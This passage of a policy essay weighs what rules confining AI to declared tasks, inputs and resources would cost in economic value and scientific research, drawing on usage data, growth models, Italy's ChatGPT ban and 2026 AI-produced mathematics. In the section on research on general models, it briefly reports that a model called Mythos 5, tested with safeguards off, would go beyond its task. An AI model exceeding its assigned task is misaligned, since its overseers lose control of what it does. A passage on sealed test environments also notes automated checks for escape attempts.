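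These approaches can be combined. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) recommends identifying a particular harm and then the party best placed to prevent it. The maker of an app is probably best placed to prevent a wrong insulin dose, and a deployment licence suits that problem well. The developer is best placed to prevent the theft of a model. A general assistant fits more naturally under rules for companies, which do not require a list of tasks and so would not ban it. But under those rules, a company would not have to show that its assistant stays within any bounds unless the regulator added that requirement. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which requirements to add.

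## How much economic value depends on generality?

If a regulator licensed only narrow products, people would have discharge-letter summarisers, insulin apps and perhaps thousands of similar tools, but no general assistant. How much they would lose depends on what makes a general assistant valuable. Part of its value comes from skill at common tasks, such as correcting a letter or fixing a program, which narrow products can also do well. Part comes from handling rare tasks that nobody would build a product for, such as explaining a Hungarian pension statement from 1987. The rest comes from savings, because a company can use one model for thousands of jobs without paying to design, test and license a separate product for each.

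A rule that limited an AI system to a short list of tasks would preserve most of its skill at those tasks, but the system could no longer cover rare tasks, and companies would lose much of the saving from using one system for many tasks. The economic cost of the rule therefore depends mainly on the total value of the rare tasks and on how cheaply companies could supply them one at a time.

### How concentrated is use?

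*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the largest published study of ChatGPT. It covers the consumer product up to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Nearly 80% of a representative sample of conversations fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%.

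These three topics are very broad, so the concentration is less than it appears. "Practical guidance" could mean advice on pruning a pear tree or on asking for a pay rise. A licence for these three topics would be another broad task bound that excludes almost nothing.

Anthropic's figures for its assistant Claude are more detailed. Its Economic Index matches conversations to O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, its consumer service, in November 2025. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of use.

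The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai use that month but only 19% by February 2026, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report. The share fell partly because programmers moved to other Anthropic products and partly because new users asked about sport, shopping and home repairs. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, the top ten tasks instead rose from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February. A list of licensed tasks would therefore cover business use somewhat more easily than consumer use.

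Most tasks are very rare. Anthropic reported that the least-used 80% of tasks accounted for 12.7% of Claude.ai use and 10.5% of business use in August 2025. If that pattern held for 3,000 tasks, a list of the 600 most-used would cover about 87% of consumer use. That is less than the 98% that 500 tasks covered in the invented licence application earlier, but still most use.

These figures probably make a task list look more practical than it would be. O*NET describes jobs, so it has no good category for much of what people ask AI systems in their private lives. Its tasks are also broad enough to include dangerous requests. If the regulator split each task finely enough to exclude those requests, the list would be much longer and each entry would cover much less.

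### An example of coverage

A simple model shows how quickly the returns to a longer list diminish. Suppose people use an assistant for 10,000 tasks, and the use of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common task then gets half as much use as the first, and the hundredth gets a hundredth as much. Adding up the fractions gives the share of use that a list would cover:

- the top 100 tasks cover about 53%;
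- the top 1,000 cover about 76%;
- the remaining 9,000 share the other 24%.

Real use follows this pattern only roughly. In the example, the top ten tasks account for 30% of use, while on Claude.ai in February 2026 the top ten accounted for 19%. The curve Anthropic fitted to its August 2025 data is slightly flatter than the one in the example. If it applied to all 10,000 tasks, the top 100 would cover about 39% of use and the top 1,000 about 66%.

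Even a list of licensed tasks that covers most requests may frustrate most users. With 1,000 licensed tasks, someone who makes ten unrelated requests a week would still have less than a one in ten chance of going the week without a refusal. People whose requests are all alike, such as programmers, would have a better chance.

Companies would also have to decide which products were worth building. Suppose all this use is worth $10 billion a year, every request is worth the same, and a company can collect the full value of the requests it serves. The hundredth most common task would then be worth about $10 million a year and the thousandth about $1 million. The number of products on the market would depend on how much each one cost to build, test and license.

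| Yearly cost of each product | Products worth offering | Share of use served |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 million | About 100 | 53% |
| $1 million | About 1,000 | 76% |
| $100,000 | All 10,000 | 100% |

The number of rare tasks that narrow products could cover therefore depends on what the regulator requires for each product. If companies could build every product on the same general model and change only the instructions, filters and tests, the cost might be low enough for narrow products to cover most of these tasks. They would cover very few if each product needed its own clinical trial or its own model. Even in the cheapest case, companies would spend $1 billion a year on 10,000 separate products that a single general assistant could replace.

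A fixed cost of this kind affects the market differently from a higher price. In a preliminary estimate from the August 2025 data, Anthropic found that when a task cost businesses 10% more, they used Claude for it only about 3% less. A small tax on each request would therefore probably not reduce use much. But a licence fee would stop anyone from offering an unpopular product, even if a popular one could easily cover it.

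### What usage counts leave out

The coverage example wrongly treats every request as equally valuable. A person might ask an assistant for 50 recipes and ask only once whether to take a child to hospital. A usage count gives the recipes 50 times the weight of the hospital question, even though the hospital question probably matters more.

Anthropic tries to correct for this by valuing each work task at the average hourly wage of the Americans who do it. On that measure, the average value of tasks on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour between November 2025 and February 2026, as simple factual questions became more common. The fall is only weak evidence that the extra breadth is worth less than the core uses, because what an employer pays a worker is a poor measure of what an answer is worth to someone who could never have afforded a lawyer or a tutor.

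The computation a task takes is no better a measure of its value. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that conversations about higher-paid work tend to use more computation, but with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as much computation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that scientists use Claude most for data analysis but rank other activities as more important to their results.

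An estimate by Anthropic shows how much can depend on rare tasks. The company compared how long people would need for each task with and without Claude, and estimated that widespread use of AI could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. That estimate excluded tasks with fewer than 200 conversations in a sample of a million. When Anthropic included every task with at least 15 conversations, the estimate rose to about 5 points.

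The larger figure shows that rare tasks could be worth more than common ones, but it doesn't establish that they are. Anthropic describes the increase as mechanical. The method assumes that a time saving seen in 15 conversations would apply wherever people do that task in the economy, which is a big assumption given so few conversations, all with people who chose to ask Claude for help.

Usage counts also can't show what people would do without the assistant. Someone who asks Claude to translate a letter could use a translation program instead and lose almost nothing, but someone who asks it to reconcile three inconsistent spreadsheets might have no other tool. To measure the value of generality, a researcher would have to compare each answer with the best narrow alternative, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic collects the data for that comparison.

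### Can specialised models do the common tasks?

The evidence on skill at common tasks is fairly favourable to narrow products. In *LoRA Land*, a 2024 report, Justin Zhao and colleagues gave ten small open models extra training separately on each of 31 tasks. These specialists beat GPT-4 by ten points on average. The comparison somewhat favoured them, because GPT-4 got no extra training, and the researchers worked for a company that sells such customisation. General models have also improved a great deal since.

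In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued that most of what an AI agent does is repetitive, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format. For three open-source agents, they estimated that small specialised models could take over between 40% and 70% of the calls to a large model. They also estimated that a small model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to run as a large one. By their estimates, at least 30% of the calls would still go to a general model.

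Customers' choices in 2026 also suggest that much ordinary work does not need the strongest AI. Anthropic sells three classes of model at different prices. In February, paying Claude.ai users chose the most capable class, Opus, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Businesses that pay per request were more selective, choosing Opus more often for tasks that command higher wages. But the cheaper Claude models are also general-purpose, so their popularity does not show that customers could do without generality.

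Many specialised models also begin as general ones. Those in *LoRA Land* needed only a little extra training because the underlying models already had general language training. A strict rule for models could remove that starting point, which would make each specialised model cost far more to build.

### Weak links

Economic research on automation suggests that even perfect AI for a limited set of tasks would raise total output by less than people expect. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as a collection of tasks that all depend on one another. A restaurant with an infinitely fast cook still has to wait for its deliveries, waiters and customers. Slow tasks like these are the "weak links" that limit the whole economy's output.

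How much a shortage of one task limits total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, extra output of one task is useless without matching output of the others, like a left shoe without a right one. At one or above, a single infinitely productive task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main assumption, drawing on studies of how easily firms swap labour for machines.

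The arithmetic is simplest at 0.5. Divide all tasks into those that AI takes over, which account for a share s of total costs, and those that people go on doing. Let A be the output of the automated tasks and B the output of the rest, with both equal to 1 at the start. Total output is then:

Y = 1 / (s/A + (1 − s)/B)

At the start Y is also 1. If AI becomes perfect at its tasks, A goes to infinity and s/A falls to zero. As long as the same people keep doing the same amount of the remaining work, B stays at 1, so output rises to 1/(1 − s), or to less than that if automation is imperfect.

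Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of the American economy. Infinitely productive software would raise total output by only about 2%. They also consider AI that perfectly does half of all paid work, which is about a third of the economy. Output would rise by 50%, a large but finite gain. The table shows how much these results depend on the elasticity. For comparison, it also includes a case in which AI automates 90% of the economy.

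| Elasticity of substitution | Software (2%) | Half of paid work (33%) | Nearly everything (90%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 1,000 times |

Critics and advocates of bounded AI can both use this model. Near the top of the list, it supports the advocates. If people will still do most tasks for the next few years, a rule that keeps AI out of some of them reduces output only slightly, because the remaining human work would limit output anyway. When Anthropic allowed for weak links within each occupation, with an elasticity of 0.5, its estimate of the productivity gain fell from 1.8 points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9.

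At later stages of automation, the model supports the critics' case. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, automating half of the remainder doubles it again, and so on. Automating the last few tasks therefore adds far more output than automating the first few, and a law that permanently reserved 5% of the economy for people would cap output at 20 times its starting level. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. Jones adds that weak links may bring the risks forward while delaying the benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link to do serious damage.

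However, the model does not require the AI to be general. A thousand narrow machines that each automate one task have the same effect as one system that automates all thousand. Past automation came from narrow machines such as combine harvesters, welding robots and spreadsheets. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, America would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

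The 87% figure is less certain than it looks. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". The loss also falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3. With either figure, extending automation to new tasks still appears to have mattered more than getting better at old ones. The economic effect of a bounded-operation rule would therefore depend on how much it slowed that spread. A licence that took two years to get for each new task might be affordable for any single product but still expensive for the economy as a whole.

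Some people think the model greatly understates what general AI will do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to disagreement about weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's cautious scenario, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, annual growth would approach 10% by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows for.

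If the optimists are right, a rule that delayed automation by a few years would cost far more than one would estimate from the historical figures. But the scenarios with the fastest growth rely on AI that can do nearly all work without people, which is the kind advocates most want to prevent. That growth could not happen under Aguirre's or MIRI's limits.

### Would tool AI keep most of the benefits?

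Aguirre wants governments to stop AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" by doing without it. He gives three main reasons. People have barely begun to use the AI that already exists. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow. And the world already has physicists and biologists, who need better tools more than they need replacements.

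Aguirre acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive. He thinks the delay is worthwhile because a society that waits can still build more powerful AI later, but may not get a second chance if it rushes. This argument about risk could be right even if the economic loss were large, but he does not estimate that loss.

He would keep general assistants and give up some of their independence, so his claim also does not support the rule critics fear, which would require a closed list of tasks.

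Giving up AI systems' independence would also reduce their economic value. Aguirre wants people to stay closely involved in what a system does and to make the important decisions themselves. Under the weak-links model, human attention would then be a weak link that the law prevents anyone from removing. Anthropic, whose staff use AI agents heavily, is already close to the limit of what people can oversee. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

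Ordinary customers delegate a lot too. In a typical chat that produces a blog post, the user and Claude go back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, a product built for longer independent work, the typical user who wants a blog post gives one instruction. A law that required a person to approve each step would take away much of what these customers are paying for, although it would probably also catch some mistakes.

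In a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that research accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth. They expected AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They also thought that any AI able to take over research completely would need such a wide range of skills that it could already do many other jobs. If they are right, giving scientists better tools, the most attractive part of Aguirre's plan, would leave most of the economic gain unrealized.

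Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger against tools that only advise than against narrow systems that act. A warehouse robot or an automatic invoice processor does ordinary work without being general. But most jobs mix common tasks with rare ones. An office manager may process 200 invoices in a week and also deal with a flooded kitchen and a visa problem. An employer can automate the invoices with narrow software but still needs a person to handle the rest.

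Aguirre probably overstates what tool AI can provide if "almost everything" includes the economic growth that AI companies hope for. His claim is more plausible for what most people get from AI today. They mostly ask for advice, information and help with writing, and a general assistant that answers questions but does not act alone could provide nearly all of that.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The closest thing to a real test of losing a general assistant came in Italy in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the ban affected programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' output with the change in other European countries over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all of Europe.

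Their first paper, from April 2023, covered more than 8,000 professional users and reported that Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Searches for ways around internet blocks rose at the same time, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people had quickly found ways to evade the ban but had lost working time doing so.

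People still quote the 50% figure, but the later version of the study has different results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) followed more than 36,000 users and also looked at the quality of their code. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban. Experienced ones became less productive, but only at more routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions from ChatGPT, while experts had used it to get through routine work quickly.

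The later results are a better guide because they come from a much larger sample. They suggest that losing one assistant did not hurt programmers much overall. That may be because ChatGPT was still weak in early 2023, when it could write short pieces of code but could not work through a long task alone. An engineer who now supervises several agents would be hurt far more by losing them.

A short ban on one product is better evidence of how people cope with a sudden interruption than of what a permanent rule would do. Italian programmers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, and anyone could use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. They would have had fewer alternatives under a rule that covered every general assistant in many countries, so the Italian results may understate the damage. The results may also overstate it, because people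 had no warning and four weeks was too short to build and license the narrow products that might have replaced ChatGPT.

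## What would scientific research lose or keep?

Aguirre's case for tool AI rests partly on science, where narrow systems have already done important work. The best example is AlphaFold, which takes a protein's sequence, a string of letters that stand for its amino acids. It returns the predicted position of each atom in the folded protein, with a score for how reliable each part of the prediction is.

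Determining one protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Researchers had published fewer than 200,000 by 2022, when Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, estimated that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, though laboratories that adopt new tools early may already be unusually productive.

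AlphaFold would pass even the strictest bounded-operation rule because its input and output are so narrow. But few scientific problems come with a public archive of solved examples and an exact way to score each prediction, as protein structure prediction did. A mathematician trying to prove a new theorem may need an idea from any branch of mathematics, and usually can't tell in advance which one.

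### What general models have done

The big mathematical results of 2026 came mostly from general models. In October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the proof alongside new results in computer science and quantum physics.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that certain polynomials are easy to define but take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to compute. Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart to P versus NP. The two proofs appeared about four hours apart and share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

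OpenAI said that an earlier result, the disproof in May of a geometry conjecture about unit distances, came from a general-purpose reasoning model. The model had no special training in mathematics and no software for searching through proof strategies. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, quotes the company as saying that ten more results in August came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". The local smoothing proof therefore probably came from a general model too.

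An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP and wrote the 70-page paper, with some help from staff on presentation. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that it also translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic sometimes adds more specialised tools, such as Prove2Me, a planning tool it gave to a team of agents to put the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, but the underlying model there was again general-purpose.

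*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested off-the-shelf agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. One problem was to take a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and redo it in four, which had taken one of the original paper's authors about a day. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

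### Which of this work would fit within bounds?

Chandra and colleagues also ran a version of the test that comes close to a bounded deployment. They switched off web search and put each agent in a sealed environment with two processors, 4 GB of memory and a time limit of eight hours for most problems. Astra still solved 46 of the 50. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without the web. An automated review of the agents' actions found no escapes from the environment.

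So an internet ban reduced these agents' performance very little, and since each agent made only one attempt per problem, even Astra's drop of three could be due to chance. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This is useful to physicists, but it also makes an input bound weaker as a safety measure, because cutting a model off from the web does not remove the chemistry it learned in training.

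Proof search fits even better, because ordinary software can check the result. Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026), in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 tools for working with Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, on a machine without internet access. It proved 10 of the 12 problems from a difficult university mathematics competition. A licence for this kind of system might read as follows:

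- **Task:** prove or disprove one statement written in Lean.
- **Input:** the statement and a library of known theorems.
- **Resource:** three hours on a sealed computer, with no network access for the agent.
- **Output:** a file that the checker accepts, with any comments in English removed; the system deletes everything else.

As with the delivery schedules, it would not matter how the model reached its answer. People would still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the theorem they intended, since a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Lean's standard library.

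Many of this year's results might have fitted such a licence. In October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from one agent and one prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,000 to $11,000 including failures, which many universities could afford.

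Other results needed far more resources. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and "millions of dollars" to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A developer could declare those figures as a resource bound and stay within them, but a limit of 10,000 agents would reassure few regulators.

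Costs are also hard to predict for longer projects. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $27 per run at its highest setting, but one run in 20 cost more than $90. A laboratory that set its spending limit at twice the average would lose some of the longest runs, which may well be on the hardest problems.

The strict output bound would allow Anthropic's 73,000 lines of Lean but not the 70-page paper that explains them. Mathematicians would know that VP ≠ VNP is true but would have a hard time finding out why. OpenAI already describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. A regulator could allow explanations as well, but ordinary software can't check those, so the developer would have to rely on filters and testing again.

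A valid proof can also be dangerous. Willison notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on having Claude look for cryptographic weaknesses, and it found some. One of the ten problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* is in lattice cryptography, which supplies new methods of encryption. If somebody asks for a faster way to break a code, the checker will pass a correct answer. Regulators could read each problem first and refuse the dangerous ones, which is easier than filtering a chatbot's conversations. They would still miss some, because a theorem's practical uses are often unclear until after it is proved.

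### When the system chooses what to do

Bounds are looser when researchers let the system choose the direction. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude began by generating and trying 650 ideas, according to Anthropic, and found a new lower bound instead of a proof. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis followed in November. A declared task of "work on the Riemann hypothesis" would cover a large part of mathematics. Claude could still have done the work on a sealed computer, so a regulator could accept the loose task bound in exchange for tight resource bounds.

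That trade is less attractive in biology. Google DeepMind describes how the microbiologist José Penadés asked its Co-Scientist agent about a family of superbugs. His team had spent most of a decade working out how these bacteria spread antibiotic resistance and had not yet published the answer. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations, with the team's own hypothesis ranked first. Yet a system that can explain how resistance spreads may also help someone to spread it. No checker can distinguish the two uses, and running the system on a sealed computer doesn't help if the answer itself is dangerous.

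Scientists often use general assistants for open-ended work. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas. A rule that allowed only closed tasks with checkable answers would prohibit this use.

The loss may be modest for now, at least in physics. Chandra and colleagues say that when a problem proves too hard, current agents are poor at replacing it with an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers base this on their own experience, which they could not quantify. Penadés had a better experience, but he had already chosen the question.

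| Work | Kind of system | Fit with declared bounds |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's predictions | Specialised | Very good; the limits follow from the design |
| Local smoothing conjecture | Probably a general model | Good for the search, if the resources are modest; poor for the explanation |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | General model with a proof checker | The same |
| Physics calculations | General models with ordinary coding tools | Good for inputs and resources; answers need an expert to check them |
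| Attempt on the Riemann hypothesis | General model with a coding tool | Loose task bound, but a sealed computer could contain it |
| Superbug hypotheses | AI agent for scientific research | Poor; useful and dangerous questions overlap |

All these judgements concern whole systems. If the law required bounds on the model itself, only AlphaFold would clearly pass. The Claude model that proved VP ≠ VNP might not, because it could also answer questions about superbugs.

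### Time saved and the testing bottleneck

Famous proofs are a small part of science, and most researchers use AI for more ordinary work. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, the scientists surveyed said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week, although people are not very good at estimating how long a task would otherwise have taken. If that estimate is roughly right and most of the saving comes from general assistants, a strict rule would take a lot of working time away from scientists.

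Saving scientists time does not lead directly to more discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. This is the weak-links pattern within a laboratory. A biologist with 50 untested ideas gains little from a general assistant that suggests another 20, and might gain more from a narrow program that picks out the few worth testing.

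A strict rule would therefore harm some fields more than others. Mathematics would probably lose the most, because a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for an experiment. In drug research, where trials take years, narrow tools could preserve a larger share of the benefit.

AI tools that help individual scientists may also help science as a whole less than those scientists think. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found both effects named in the title of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*. If AI draws researchers towards the same few topics, adding up the hours they save will overstate the gain to science.

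### Skills that may need broad training

Advocates sometimes assume that developers could replace a general model with a set of narrow ones that are just as good. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether a network can always learn a narrow skill from narrow training. (Tegmark is also a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, so this is not a study by opponents of tool AI.)

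In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on strings of 64 ones and zeros. Each of four simple tasks was to say whether the number of ones in four particular positions was odd or even. A harder task was to do the same for all 16 of those positions together. When the training data included the simple tasks as well as the hard one, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task. When it included only the hard task, none of the 40 did. Probably the successful networks first learned to handle each group of four and then combined the results, while the networks trained only on the hard task had no easier step to start from.

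If scientific skills build on each other in this way, a model might need broad training to become good at a task like designing catalysts. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is fairly contrived and that nobody knows how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a large body of text. AlphaFold is another example of a system that did not need broad training. The effect seems most likely in work that draws on many kinds of knowledge, as much research does.

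A developer could instead train a general model and cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama, removing parts of the network and then retraining the rest on Python code. This took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch. But after enough retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed to matter least for Python. The model apparently has no separate section for Python that a developer could keep while discarding the rest.

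Cutting down a network may not satisfy a regulator who wants proof that its other skills are gone. In the experiments with ones and zeros, a cut-down network could often recover some of an unwanted skill after a little retraining. Adding a training penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero removed the unwanted skill much more thoroughly. Michaud and colleagues did not test whether their Python models had lost other abilities.

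### Research on general models

Some scientists study the general models themselves, and a strict rule could take away their subject. Safety researchers often need a model that misbehaves to find out why and test a remedy. The UK's AI Security Institute had to run Mythos 5 with some safeguards off to learn that it would go beyond its task. If a developer needed a convincing safety case before anyone could run a model, researchers would have the most trouble lawfully studying the models most worth studying.

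Advocates can reply that the world needs less research on dangerous models if nobody builds them. That is true under a permanent ban, but ControlAI and Aguirre both want to leave open building more powerful AI once people know how to control it, and learning how will take research. Researchers could keep studying existing models, which MIRI's agreement would leave running, and could probably learn from them for years, but the findings might not apply to much stronger models. General models also help write the mathematical proofs that gatekeeper designs depend on, so a ban could slow work on bounded alternatives.

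### Would a research exemption help?

The obvious remedy is to exempt research. The EU AI Act already exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Stricter rules could include a similar exemption, so that a university could use a general model for mathematics even if nobody could sell one to the public.

An exemption for research would be too easy to claim, because training a new general model is research by any ordinary definition, and AI companies employ many of the people who do it. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof and OpenAI's 372 results came from unreleased internal models. Exempting all research would leave developers free to build the systems that advocates of the requirement fear most. If the law exempted only universities, it would not cover the companies that produced these results.

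Attaching conditions to the work would be more sensible. Governments already allow approved laboratories to keep dangerous pathogens under strict security, and a licence for AI research could specify the computers, staff, network connections and amount of computation. The offline test by Chandra and colleagues shows that physicists could do a lot under such conditions, although the agents still had to contact the companies that ran the models. To cut that last connection, a university would need its own copy of the model, which the developer might refuse to provide and thieves would want to steal. Chandra and colleagues already worry that harder problems will favour well-funded physicists, and the cost of secure facilities would probably add to that advantage.

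Conditions like these would preserve the use of existing general models much better than the development of new ones. Advocates could allow a few supervised training runs for science, but a model good enough to advance every field would be close to what they want to prevent. The range of scores in *TheoPhysEval* gives a rough idea of what physicists would lose if they had only weaker models. With web access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, solved 27 of the 50 problems, compared with Astra's 49. Chandra and colleagues think that even the weakest agents they tested would do substantially better if a physicist checked their work and asked for corrections. The gap would therefore be smaller in practice, but physicists would have to spend more time on each problem.

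## Would development move abroad?

Instead of obeying the rule, a company could move its staff and computers to a country without it. The incentive to move would depend on whether the law covers selling an AI system in a country or developing one there.

A rule on selling AI systems applies wherever the systems were developed. The EU AI Act is mainly this kind of rule, so a Californian company that offers a model to Europeans must comply, even if it moves its laboratory to Singapore. A rule on development applies to work done inside the country, even if the company sells nothing there. ControlAI's briefs cover both, since they would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system without a safety case.

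### Two comparisons

A company facing a rule on selling compares the cost of complying with the profit it makes in that market, while one facing a rule on developing compares it with the cost of moving. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company makes $2 billion a year in its home country and $8 billion elsewhere, would have to spend $4 billion to move, and plans five years ahead.

| What the rule covers | Yearly cost of complying | Complying for five years | Avoiding the rule for five years | Cheaper choice |
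|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Selling | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion in lost home profit | Comply |
| Selling | $3 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion in lost home profit | Leave the market |
| Developing | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $4 billion to move | Comply |
| Developing | $1 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion to move | Move |
| Both | $1 billion | $5 billion | $14 billion for the move and lost home profit | Comply |

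If the same evidence satisfies both parts of the rule, as in the last row, moving abroad helps a company only if it also gives up its home customers. Adding a rule on selling can therefore keep development at home.

This changes if nobody can comply. A company that stays can't lawfully develop anything and loses $50 billion of profit over five years. If it moves, it pays $4 billion and loses its home customers, but keeps $40 billion of profit from the rest of the world. A de facto ban in one country gives companies a much stronger reason to move than an expensive licence does.

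### Products withheld from Europe

The most systematic evidence on rules about selling comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest share in the EU, at about 26% of its releases.

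The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data-protection law. They call this tentative because they had to rely on public sources. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Most models arrived in Europe on time, and delays became rarer. Europeans once waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, though European developers could build on it immediately. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late or missing. One possible reason is that regulators had clarified how data-protection law applies to language models. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that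 the European Parliament was also considering a package to make the EU's data rules more workable for AI.

Some well-known products followed the same pattern. In early October 2024, OpenAI gave British users an advanced voice mode for ChatGPT but withheld it from the EU, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted. EU subscribers got it later that month. Apple said in June 2024 that it did not expect to offer its new AI features in the EU that year, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

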